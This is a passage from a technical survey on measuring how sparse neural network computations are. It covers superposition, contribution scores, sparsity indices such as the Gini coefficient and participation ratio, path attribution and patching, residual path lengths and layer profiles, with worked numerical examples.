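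Edges and paths add information about how units work together. Two neurons can both matter without either affecting the other, and only a count of edges shows this. Paths show how effects combine across all layers, but scoring them takes special methods. The definition of a unit can also vary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the same neuron at two positions in a text as two units, so the number of available units grows with the length of the text.

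### Superposition and the choice of basis

A layer's representation can be divided into neurons or into features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in small ReLU networks, including one with five features and only two dimensions to represent them in. Such networks can represent more features than they have dimensions if only a few features are active at a time.

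Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is active, the neurons' activities are −0.5 and 0.87. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for the second feature and −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. But if the first two features are active together, the result for each is only 0.5 instead of 1. This error, called interference, is rare when features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition.

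When the second feature is active alone, the layer uses one of its three features but both of its neurons, so its activity is sparse if we count features and dense if we count neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general pattern as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

The same problem can occur without superposition, because the sparsity of a list of numbers depends on the axes (the basis) used to write it down. Suppose a layer has 100 activities, one equal to 1 and the rest 0, and the output is the active one multiplied by a weight of 1. Rotating the axes can turn these into 100 activities of 0.1, each with a weight of 0.1. The output is still 1, but it now comes from 100 equal contributions of 0.01 instead of from a single unit.

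Inside an MLP block, such a rotation would change the function, because each neuron applies its nonlinearity to its own value. The neuron axes are therefore called a privileged basis. The block's output has no preferred axes, because it is a weighted mixture of the neurons' activities. Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of MLP output coordinates in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences where the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They found that the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, and they suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference.

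Researchers can also learn a new basis with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. SAEs are trained to be sparse, so the sparsity of the result is partly due to the method. They also reproduce the activity imperfectly. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the leftover error could be included in a circuit as its own unit, which can make the circuit look sparser than it is because the error itself may be dense.

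SAE features were not clearly better than neurons in either study. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the verb choice almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as the SAE circuits. Li and Subramani found that SAE circuits in Gemma 2 2B were only slightly more consistent across examples than neuron circuits. Neurons may also mix unrelated concepts less than they appear to. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons generalising across related patterns.

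### Scoring each unit

The simplest score is a unit's activity, but an active unit has no effect on the output if later layers don't use it. A contribution score accounts for this by combining the unit's activity with the output's sensitivity to it. This score also stays the same under the ReLU rescaling described above, which multiplies the activity by 10 and divides the sensitivity by 10.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared the contributions and activities of channels in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Contributions were sparser than activities at every layer they examined. A channel's contribution depends on which output the researcher wants to explain, since a channel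 can matter for "panda" but not for "violin". Melander and colleagues used the score of the class the network ranked highest for each image.

Ablation measures a unit's effect directly, but it can miss units that substitute for each other. If the output is the larger of two identical signals, ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero, even though removing both eliminates the output. This also happens in language models, where other attention heads often compensate for an ablated one.

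Methods that estimate the effect of ablation can give very different results. Li and Subramani used two, EAP-IG and RelP, which both multiply the change in a unit's activity by an estimate of the output's sensitivity. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over points between two inputs, while RelP replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. On the same examples, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Their coarse circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit). Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when EAP-IG found both, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

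### Choosing a reference value

A component's contribution is its share of the difference between the output on one input and the output on some reference. Suppose the output is the sum of two neurons' activities. The first neuron has an activity of 11 on this input and 10 on average, and the second has 3 on this input and 0 on average. Compared with zero, the first contributes 11 and the second 3. Compared with the average, the first contributes 1 and the second 3, so the ranking reverses.

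Comparing a unit's activation with zero shows what produces the output at all, comparing it with an average shows what makes this input unusual, and comparing it with its value on a matched input isolates a single difference. For example, Arora and colleagues paired "The parents" with "The parent" to cancel out everything the model does for both and leave only how it handles number. When they scored units against zero instead, MLP neurons still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs. Ablation involves the same choice. Setting a unit to zero is simple but can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

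*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* examines in detail how the choice of reference affects path scores for one neuron in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The references were a black, a grey and a white image, and the average of all images. Generally, at least 80% of the neuron's 10, 100 or 1,000 strongest paths were the same under the black image as under any other reference. This comparison left out almost half of the 1,012 images, on which every path from the neuron scored exactly zero. The neuron's net contribution changed more between references than the totals of its positive and negative paths did. On a few images, nearly all paths changed sign because the neuron's activity fell between its levels on the two references being compared.

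### One input or an average

Suppose a network has 100 units, and each of 100 inputs needs only one unit, a different one each time. If the units' scores are averaged over the inputs, all 100 averages are equal, so the network doesn't look sparse from the averages alone.

Averaging signed contributions can also make a dense computation look sparse. If one unit contributes +1 on every input, and 99 others contribute +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, every input uses all 100 units equally, but the average contribution is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the rest. In a real transformer image classifier, the patterns of contributions from pairs of attention heads changed sign between different images of pill bottles.

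It is best to compute sparsity twice, first for each input, averaging the results, and then from the absolute contributions averaged across inputs. Each input's absolute contributions should first be scaled to the same total, or the inputs with the largest outputs will dominate. If both calculations give about five units, most inputs use the same five. If the first gives five and the second gives five hundred, different inputs use different units, as they would in a large collection of shallow circuits.

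### Turning the scores into one number

In this example, one of 100 units contributes 50, fifty contribute 1 each, and the other 49 contribute nothing, for a total of 100. In the formulas below, *c* is a unit's contribution, |*c*| is its absolute value, and *N* is the number of units.

**Fraction for half the total.** This index is the smallest fraction of the *N* units whose |*c*| values add up to at least half of Σ|*c*|. The top unit contributes 50, which is half the total, so the index is 1/100, or 1%. The result depends heavily on the threshold. Reaching 60% of the total takes 11 units, and reaching 90% takes 41.

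The **participation ratio** is (Σ|*c*|)² / Σ*c*². Here it gives 100² / (50² + 50 × 1²) = 10,000 / 2,550 = 3.9. If *m* units contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, the result would be *m*, so researchers read it as an effective number of units.

The **exponential of the entropy** is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each unit's share of the total |*c*| and zeros are left out. The large unit has a share of 0.5 and each of the 50 small ones has 0.01, so the entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 50 × 0.01 × ln 100 = 2.65, and its exponential is 14.1. This is also an effective number of units and equals *m* for *m* equal units, but it gives more weight to small contributions.

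Economists use the **Gini coefficient** to measure inequality of wealth. It equals 1 − 2Σ *p*ₖ(*N* − *k* + ½)/*N*, where the shares *p*ₖ are sorted from smallest to largest and *k* is the position in that order. It is 0 when all units contribute equally and approaches 1 when one unit contributes everything. For this list it is 0.735.

A second list, with ten units contributing 10 each and ninety contributing nothing, has the same total. The table compares the two lists and shows how adding 900 units that contribute nothing, or duplicating every unit, changes the results for the first list.

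| Index | One 50, fifty 1s | Ten 10s | First list plus 900 zeros | First list duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units for half the total | 1 (1%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Units for 90% of the total | 41 (41%) | 9 (9%) | 41 (4.1%) | 82 (41%) |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 10 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Exponential of entropy | 14.1 | 10 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.735 | 0.900 | 0.974 | 0.735 |

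Which of the first two lists is sparser depends on the index. The count for half the total and the participation ratio rank the list with one dominant unit as sparser. The count for 90%, the entropy and the Gini coefficient rank the list with ten equal units as sparser, because they give more weight to the fifty small contributions.

The gap can be very wide in a large network. Adding a million units with contributions of 0.0001 each to the first list would raise the participation ratio to only 16, but the exponential of the entropy to about 7,500. A plot of coverage against the number of units shows both the dominant unit and the long tail, so it is worth publishing alongside any single index.

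### Relative and absolute counts

The last two columns of the table show the difference between counting the units that contribute and measuring their share of the network. Adding 900 dead units that contribute nothing doesn't change the number of contributing units, so the participation ratio and the exponential of the entropy stay the same. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.735 to 0.974 because the contributing units are now a smaller share of the network. Duplicating the list doubles the participation ratio and the exponential of the entropy but doesn't change the Gini coefficient.

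Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen indices against six criteria and found that only the Gini coefficient met them all. Two of the criteria are that adding zeros to a list of values should increase its sparsity and that duplicating the list should leave its sparsity unchanged. These criteria are sensible for a relative measure, but they rule out any index that counts how many units contribute to the computation. So the result doesn't show that the Gini coefficient is the best choice for every question.

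Their analysis includes the ratio √(Σ*c*²) / Σ|*c*|, which is 1 divided by the square root of the participation ratio. They report that this ratio also fails a third criterion, that adding the same amount to every unit should reduce sparsity, but this appears to be an algebra mistake. In their test case, adding 0.5 to each of 1, 3 and 5 raises the participation ratio from 2.31 to 2.46, so sparsity falls, as the criterion requires.

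Relative and absolute counts can also lead to different conclusions from real data. In Li and Subramani's models, neuron circuits share a much smaller fraction of their units between examples than circuits of heads and blocks do, but a much larger number. The top 10% of units is 23 to 119 heads and blocks, or roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. Reuse of 88.6% therefore means about 20 to 105 shared heads and blocks, while reuse of 3.9% means about 900 to 1,400 shared neurons.

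A comparison of networks should therefore include both the effective number of units and the total number. Deeper networks usually have more units, and a relative index can rise for that reason alone. It also helps to report how many units are dead, meaning inactive on every input, and to repeat the calculation without them. If all 49 zeros in the first list were dead units, leaving them out would lower its Gini coefficient from 0.735 to 0.480.

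### When contributions cancel

Suppose forty of the fifty small contributions in the first list change from +1 to −1. The net output falls from 100 to 50 + 10 − 40 = 20. The indices above don't change because they use absolute values, but the cancellation ratio, Σ|*c*| / |Σ*c*|, rises from 1 to 100/20 = 5. If all fifty became negative, the net output would be zero and the ratio would be undefined, so it is safer to report the positive and negative totals as well.

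Coverage becomes misleading when it is calculated as a share of the net output. The largest unit now accounts for 50/20, or 250%, of the output. A result of 100% can be just as misleading. If four of the ten equal units in the second list become negative, the net output is 60 − 40 = 20, and two positive units account for all of it. But the other eight units are just as strong, so those two supply only 20% of the absolute total.

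Absolute coverage avoids these results but can overstate how many units a circuit needs. If two units contribute +50 and −50 on every input, they make up a large share of the absolute total, but removing both might change nothing. An ablation test is needed to check whether removing them affects the output.

Measured cancellation also depends on the size of the units. Splitting a unit into smaller parts can raise the cancellation ratio but never lower it, because the parts may have opposite signs. In the digit classifier, the neuron from the reference check was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Its 16,384 paths through the next two layers included strong positive and negative ones that almost cancelled. Melander and colleagues found a similar pattern in the early layers of ResNet-50, where channels with large positive contributions at some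 image positions also had large negative ones at others. They could see this because they separated the signs before summing over positions. A formula in their supplement sums over positions first, which would leave each channel with a single sign.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* also treats paths as a sparser description of this neuron's effects than later neurons are, because the fraction of paths needed for a good reconstruction was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of neurons. But there are 16,384 paths and only 128 neurons in each of the two later layers, so the number of paths needed was within a factor of two of the number of neurons needed.

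The table below matches common questions to a unit and an index.

| Question | Unit | Index |
|---|---|---|
| How many units produce this output? | Neurons or learned features | Participation ratio or exponential of entropy, for each input |
| How unevenly does a layer divide the work? | Neurons or channels | Gini coefficient, with the number of dead units |
| How small a circuit can perform the task? | Heads, neurons or edges | Number and fraction of units at a chosen coverage, checked by ablation |
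| Do different inputs use the same units? | Neurons or learned features | Effective number from average absolute scores, compared with the per-input average |
| Do strong effects oppose each other? | Edges or paths | Cancellation ratio, with positive and negative totals |
| How many connections can be removed? | Weights | Fraction remaining at a chosen accuracy |

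## Measuring the contribution of whole paths

The hypothesis is about paths that run through many layers, but most of the scores in the last section apply to one neuron, head or edge at a time. Scoring whole paths is harder because a method has to add up or rank their contributions without listing every path.

### Adding up paths from the weights alone

The simplest score for a path is the product of its weights. Suppose the four hidden neurons in the small network are a1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2), a2 = ReLU(x1 − 3x2), b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and b2 = ReLU(2a2 − a1), and the output is y = b1 + b2.

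| Path | Product of weights | Contribution on the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → a1 → b1 → y | 2 | 2 |
| x2 → a1 → b1 → y | 1 | 1 |
| x1 → a1 → b2 → y | −2 | 0 |
| x2 → a1 → b2 → y | −1 | 0 |
| x1 → a2 → b1 → y | 1 | 0 |
| x2 → a2 → b1 → y | −3 | 0 |
| x1 → a2 → b2 → y | 2 | 0 |
| x2 → a2 → b2 → y | −6 | 0 |

The absolute values of the eight products add up to 18. One pass through the network gives the same total without listing any paths if we first replace each weight with its absolute value, remove the ReLUs and set both inputs to 1. Then a1 = 3, a2 = 4, b1 = 3 + 4 = 7, b2 = 3 + 8 = 11 and y = 18. Each neuron's value is the sum of the products over all paths that reach it, so the work grows with the number of edges instead of the number of paths.

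This total is the simplest version of the path norm, which *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced to limit a network's complexity. Other versions raise each product to a power before adding. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) point out in *Path-SGD* that the ReLU rescaling described in the last section doesn't change the path norm, although it does change scores based on single weights.

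In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) used the same total to build a pruning method called SynFlow. It scores each edge by the part of the total that runs through it, so a2 → b2 scores 2 + 6 = 8 out of 18. They removed the lowest-scoring edges from untrained networks in 100 rounds, recalculating the scores each round. When they removed more than about 97% of the weights, the remaining networks trained to higher accuracy than networks pruned with scores that used training data. Because the weights were still random when the edges were scored, the result shows which edges keep a network trainable but gives little evidence about which ones a trained network uses.

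Every path crosses each layer once, so the edge scores in any layer of the small network add up to 18. Edges in layers with more edges therefore have lower scores on average. In a network with 784 inputs, 128 neurons in each hidden layer and a single output, the average score of an edge in the first layer is 1/784 of the average for an edge into the output. A ranking that pools edges from all layers will put most of the first layer near the bottom for this reason alone.

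The path products also depend on one another. The small network has ten weights, but rescaling any of its four hidden neurons changes the weights without changing any product, so only six of the eight products can vary freely. In larger networks, only a tiny fraction of the products can vary freely. For this reason, *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sum over all paths with one based on a set of independent paths.

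These scores also ignore the input, which is a more serious problem for testing the hypothesis. On the input (1, 1), a2 receives 1 − 3 = −2, so its ReLU outputs zero. b2 receives −3 and also outputs zero, which leaves y = b1 = a1 = 3. The two paths that produce this output account for only a sixth of the path norm, while the path with the largest product contributes nothing. Taking absolute values of the weights also hides cancellation. Setting all inputs to 1 gives a corner pixel that is always black the same importance as a pixel in the middle of the image.

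### Dividing an output change among paths

Complete Path Contribution, from *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* by Liu, Faragalla and colleagues, takes the input into account and builds on integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes integrated gradients as a way to divide a change in output among the inputs by moving in small steps along a straight line from a reference input to the real one and adding up the effect of each step.

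The points on the straight line from the reference input x′ to the real input x are x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 to 1. The total change in the output along this line is the integral of its rate of change with respect to α. By the chain rule, that rate is a sum over the components of the input, in which component i contributes the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the partial derivative of the output with respect to that component.

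The chain rule also applies inside the network. The output's sensitivity to one input is a sum over all the paths that start there, and each path supplies the product of the sensitivities along its edges. Exchanging the sum and the integral gives each path its own term:

contribution of a path = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (product of edge sensitivities at α) dα

The contributions add up exactly to the output change because they are the terms of that change when it is written as a longer sum. For a ReLU neuron, the sensitivity along an incoming edge is the edge's weight when the neuron is on and zero when it is off. In the small network, with (0, 0) as the reference, a1 and b1 stay on and a2 and b2 stay off along the whole line, so the contributions are those in the last column of the table, which add up to the output, 3.

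A neuron's contribution is the sum of its paths' contributions, so the contributions of all neurons in a layer also add up to the output change. Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, which introduces a small error. Liu and colleagues used 512 steps in a vision transformer, an image classifier made of attention and MLP blocks, and the error was between 0.05% and 1.1% of the output change for the four image classes they examined.

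### Contributions compared with interventions

A formula whose path contributions always sum to the output could still divide that output arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues use a toy model to compare the formula with interventions. The model has two inputs, a and b, a neuron c = ab, and an output d = a + b − c = a + b − ab. It has four paths: a → d, b → d, a → c → d and b → c → d.

The direct paths contribute a and b. For a → c → d, the inputs at a fraction α of the way are αa and αb. The sensitivity of c to a is αb, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so the path contributes −ab/2. The path b → c → d contributes the same.

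Path patching measures a path's contribution by changing the input to that path alone. To make this possible, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) first rewrites the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. The toy model becomes a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂. If the replacement input is zero, patching either path through c removes the whole product, so each of them gets a score of −ab. If all the other paths are set to zero, restoring one of these two paths does nothing, because the product is still zero.

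A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a path's effect over every combination of patched and unpatched other paths. The table shows all four scores for a = 1 and b = 2, where the true output is 1.

| Path | Contribution | Patch only this path | Keep only this path | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
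| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Patching paths one at a time counts the product twice, while keeping only one path at a time leaves it out. The contributions match the Shapley values, which are impractical to calculate directly because each of *k* paths requires 2^(*k*−1) combinations. In the example, the two paths from *a* contribute 1 and −1, so a score for whole neurons would be zero for *a*, although *a* is active and both its paths are strong.

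The even split between the two paths through c depends on a and b rising together along a straight line. If a rises to its full value first and b follows, the path from a gets nothing and the path from b gets −ab. Contributions are guaranteed to match Shapley values only in special cases, such as networks that are linear in each path's copy of the input, which ReLU networks generally aren't. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the 100 strongest paths from one neuron in a digit classifier under 3,001 combinations of patched neurons. The contributions stayed close to the patching effects, and the gap was usually much smaller than the variation between combinations.

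Contributions divide a change in the output among paths, whereas patching tests whether a proposed set of paths is enough to reproduce the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced this kind of patching and used it to measure the effect of one attention head on another while freezing all the other heads.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to arbitrary sets of paths and applied it to induction, in which a language model repeats what followed a word earlier in the text. In the simplest account, a first-layer head marks each token (a word or part of a word) with the token before it. A second-layer induction head then finds the token marked with the current one and copies it. Even in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. On this scale, 0% means predicting no better than when all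 paths through those heads receive unrelated text, and 100% means having the same prediction error as the original model on every token. Adding paths that carry the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%.

### Searching for the strongest paths

Liu and colleagues use a best-first search to find the strongest paths without scoring all of them. The search works with prefixes, such as x2 → a2, which stands for every path that begins that way. For each prefix, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the strength of any path that starts with it, by multiplying the prefix's product by the largest product of any continuation. A single backward pass finds these largest products for all neurons.

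The small network shows how this works if we remove its ReLUs, so that every path's contribution on (1, 1) equals its product of weights. The largest continuation has a size of 1 from a1 and 2 from a2. The prefix x1 therefore has a bound of 2, and x2 has a bound of 3 × 2 = 6. The search keeps all prefixes in a priority queue, a list ordered by bound, and goes through these steps:

1. It takes x2 from the front and replaces it with x2 → a1 (bound 1) and x2 → a2 (bound 6).
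2. It takes x2 → a2 and replaces it with x2 → a2 → b1 (bound 3) and x2 → a2 → b2 (bound 6).
3. It completes the second of these as x2 → a2 → b2 → y, with an exact strength of 6.

A complete path is now at the front of the queue. Every other entry has a smaller bound, so no other path can be stronger, and the search returns this one. It then finds x2 → a2 → b1 → y, with a strength of 3, in the same way. A user who wants only the top two paths can stop here. The four paths that start at x1 are still represented by a single entry with a bound of 2, which the search never has to expand.

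With real contributions, the sensitivities change along the line between the reference and the input as ReLUs turn on and off. The algorithm finds the largest continuation at each step along this line and adds these maxima to get the bound. The maxima may come from different continuations, so the bound can be higher than the strength of any actual path. The search still returns the correct paths, but it may have to open many more prefixes and is not guaranteed to finish quickly.

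In a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, the search found the top 100,000 of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. Memory was a bigger problem than speed. The run peaked at 80 GB, but the laptop had only 36 GB of memory, so it had to compress memory and move some of it to disk. A version that stores fewer prefixes cut the queue from 3.7 million entries to about 200,000 in a smaller test, but took between 1.8 and 12 times as long across nine runs. For GPT-2 small, an early language model, storing just the sensitivities between one pair of layers would take 2.5 TB.

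Picking the strongest neurons or edges layer by layer is a poor substitute for measuring whole paths. In a smaller network, an edge-based search had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested to include all the strongest ones, and a neuron-based search had to list about 10,000 times as many. Some of the strongest paths evidently run through neurons that don't rank highly in their own layers.

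### How concentrated the contributions are

Liu and colleagues made their main measurement of concentration on a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on the MNIST digits. The network has 784 × 128³, or about 1.64 billion, paths to each output. They found that less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output change, compared with about 1% of a layer's edges and nearly 10% of its neurons. They conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths than at the level of edges or neurons.

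| Unit | Number available | Share for half the output | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one hidden layer | 128 | nearly 10% | about 12 |
| Edges between two hidden layers | 16,384 | about 1% | about 160 |
| Paths to one output | 1.64 billion | under 0.1% | up to 1.6 million |

The ranking reverses in absolute terms. The network has only about 133,000 weights leading to one output, so 1.6 million paths would be 12 times the number of weights, which is too many for anyone to interpret one by one.

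The percentages are also close to what counting alone would give. If 10% of the neurons in each hidden layer matter, then 10% × 10% = 1% of the edges between hidden layers join two neurons that matter, and 0.1% of the paths pass through three. This isn't a full null model, because the top neurons in each layer could account for half of the output even if the paths that join them didn't. Still, the drop from 10% to 0.1% is only weak evidence of additional structure in the paths. An untrained network of the same shape would be a better comparison.

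Coverage here is also a share of the net output, so the greater cancellation among paths can change how many paths are needed to cover half of that output.

The same counting suggests that the search is limited in deep networks. If 10% of the neurons mattered in each of the 12 hidden layers, about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ paths would run only through those neurons. The top 100,000 paths might then account for very little of the output.

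An earlier paper, *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020), found a single path that stood out, though on a much coarser graph in which each unit was a group of 650 neurons. It applied mathematically the same path score to an LSTM, a type of network that processes text word by word and keeps a memory as it goes, to study how the model chooses between "run" and "runs" after a subject such as "the boys". One path through the second layer's memory was the strongest in every kind of sentence. When the verb came straight after the subject, there were 16 paths, and this one accounted for 47% of the positive contributions for singular subjects and 33% for plural ones. In the longest sentences, which had 41,561 paths, it accounted for 7% and 3%.

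Most of the positive contributions came from other paths in every case, so Lu and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that those paths are insignificant in comparison. They also ran an intervention on the units that define the main path from the subject. When they fixed everything except those units at its average, accuracy on the longest sentences was 69%, compared with 96% for the full model and 50% for guessing. When they fixed only those units, accuracy fell to 55%. The units were therefore essential but not sufficient for full accuracy. Fixing them also blocks every other path that runs through them, so the intervention tests the units more than a single path.

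### Cancellation between paths

In the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues compared cancellation among edges with cancellation among paths. For each of the 128 neurons in the first hidden layer, and for every combination of the ten digits and ten outputs, they divided the neuron's contribution first among its 128 edges to the next layer and then among the 16,384 paths that continue through the next two layers. The cancellation ratio was about three times as high for paths as for edges, and networks trained from three random starting points gave almost the same result.

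Splitting units never lowers this ratio, so only the size of the rise is informative. If each edge's 128 onward paths were equally strong and had random signs, the ratio would rise about 14-fold. If only about six of them had any strength, it would rise about threefold. A threefold rise therefore shows that many strong effects oppose each other, but this can happen without the network having learned a special mechanism.

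Cancellation was also common in a three-layer network that Liu and colleagues fitted to recordings from 36 cells in a mouse retina. Treating each group of matching neurons as one unit gives 256 paths per cell, and the sizes of their contributions typically added up to 6.2 times the net output. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the paths behaved very similarly over time for the cell they examined. This check is important for any claim about paths, because a result that changes with the random seed explains little.

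### Path lengths in residual networks

In the networks discussed so far, every path has the same number of layers. Residual connections create paths of different lengths, which raises the question of whether a very deep network uses its depth. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied this in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, using a 110-layer image classifier with 54 residual modules.

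A path can enter or skip each module, so there are 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, paths. Only one goes through all 54 modules, and one skips them all. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 54 coin tosses, so the average path goes through 27 modules and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

To find out which path lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues picked random paths of each length and measured the gradient that reached the input through each one. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules in the path. They multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length, and almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 modules. These make up 0.45% of all paths, or about 80 trillion.

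These short paths are still 10 to 34 layers deep, since each module has two layers, and that is deep enough for plenty of composition. They may also get longer as the network gets deeper. If each module passes on *r* times as much gradient as the connection around it, the average path length, weighted by gradient, is *n* × *r*/(1 + *r*) for *n* modules. An *r* of 0.27 gives 11.5 modules out of 54, which fits the measurements. With 108 modules and the same *r*, the average would be 23. It would stay the same only if *r* fell as the network grew.

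Veit and colleagues also trained a network using only a random 23 of its 54 modules in each batch, which gives an average path length of 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports their claim that training doesn't need the long paths, but it is weaker evidence about which paths the finished network uses, because skipping random modules also changes training in other ways.

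Veit and colleagues then deleted modules from a trained network. Removing almost any single module made no noticeable difference, while removing any layer from VGG, an older network without residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. After ten deletions the error was around 20%. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, which is about a thousandth, not a millionth as Veit and colleagues report. Their formula implies that these deletions remove 66% of the paths through five modules, 92% of those through eleven and 98.5% of those through seventeen. The network kept most of its accuracy after losing most of its effective paths, so many of them must have been redundant.

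As a measure of contributions, this method also can't detect cancellation, because it adds up the sizes of gradients regardless of their directions. And splitting the gradient into paths doesn't split the network's output into paths. With two modules, for example, the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)), and the last term mixes a path through both modules with one that skips the first. Complete Path Contribution solves both problems by integrating along a line from a reference.

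A follow-up, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), tested whether width could replace depth. A 14-layer network with ten parallel modules in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of weights had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. An eight-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. *On residual network depth* (2025) still presents the idea that short paths contribute most as a compelling explanation of why such deep networks can be trained.

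### Path lengths in transformers

The evidence from transformers is more limited. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, searched for the most influential path from each word to the output in BERT, an early language model. At each layer, a path could go through an attention head or through the skip connection around the heads. The most influential paths took the skip connection 75.4% of the time. If that share held in every model tested, a path would pass through about 1.5 heads in a six-layer version and about three in a twelve-layer one.

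These paths may not be short, because the graph didn't separate the MLP in each layer from the skip connection around it. A path that skips every attention head could still go through every MLP. The search was also greedy, so it could miss stronger paths, and it returned only one path per word.

Liu and colleagues took two blocks at a time in a 12-block vision transformer and grouped paths by whether they went through a head or around the heads in each block. Here too, a path that avoids the heads in both blocks can still use heads and MLPs in the other ten. Paths through heads in both blocks had a small net contribution because large positive and negative effects cancelled. For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that went around the heads in both. For blocks 1 and 5, and for blocks 5 and 10, the largest share came from paths that used a head only in block 5. The heads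 in block 5 therefore mattered much more than those in blocks 1 and 10, at least for the one class in this comparison.

A backward pass could measure the full distribution of path lengths without listing the paths, by keeping a separate gradient for each number of modules passed so far. At each module, the part of the gradient that takes the skip connection keeps its count, and the part that goes through the module adds one. A 12-block transformer has 24 modules, one attention and one MLP module per block, so this takes 25 gradients instead of one. Multiplying each gradient by the change in the input and averaging along the line from the reference input to the actual input gives the net contribution of each path length. These contributions add up exactly to the change in the output. Repeating the calculation in networks with different numbers of blocks would show whether the paths that matter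 get longer as depth increases.

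## Measuring how sparsity changes from layer to layer

A ranking of whole paths combines all layers, so it doesn't show whether the computation is concentrated early in the network, late, or throughout. To find out, researchers make a layer profile by applying the same sparsity index to each layer and plotting the results against layer position. The hypothesis also predicts that later layers build on the results of earlier ones. A layer profile can't test this prediction, because a layer can be very sparse even if no later layer uses its output. Testing it requires experiments that remove or change layers.

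### How to make a layer profile

1. Choose one output and one reference input, and calculate the contribution of every unit in every layer. Contributions are all changes in the same output, so they are on one scale. Activities are not, because one layer may simply produce larger numbers than another.
2. Apply one index to each layer for each input, then average over the inputs.
3. Repeat the calculation on an untrained network of the same shape, as a null model.
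4. Plot both profiles against layer position, and give each layer's width and effective number of units.

Like the Gini coefficient, the Hoyer index that Melander and colleagues used depends on a layer's width. The index is (√*N* − √*P*)/(√*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of units in the layer and *P* is the participation ratio. It is 0 if all units contribute equally and 1 if a single unit contributes everything. If 50 units contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index is 0.60 in a layer of 256 units and 0.86 in a layer of 2,048. If a fifth of the units contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, it is 0.59 in the smaller layer and 0.57 in the larger one. Random contributions drawn from a bell curve already give an index of about 0.2, so a value above zero isn't evidence of learned structure.

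### Profiles of two image classifiers

Melander and colleagues found that contributions became sparser through the 16 blocks of ResNet-50. They got similarly sparse profiles when they explained the gap between the two highest class scores instead of the highest score alone.

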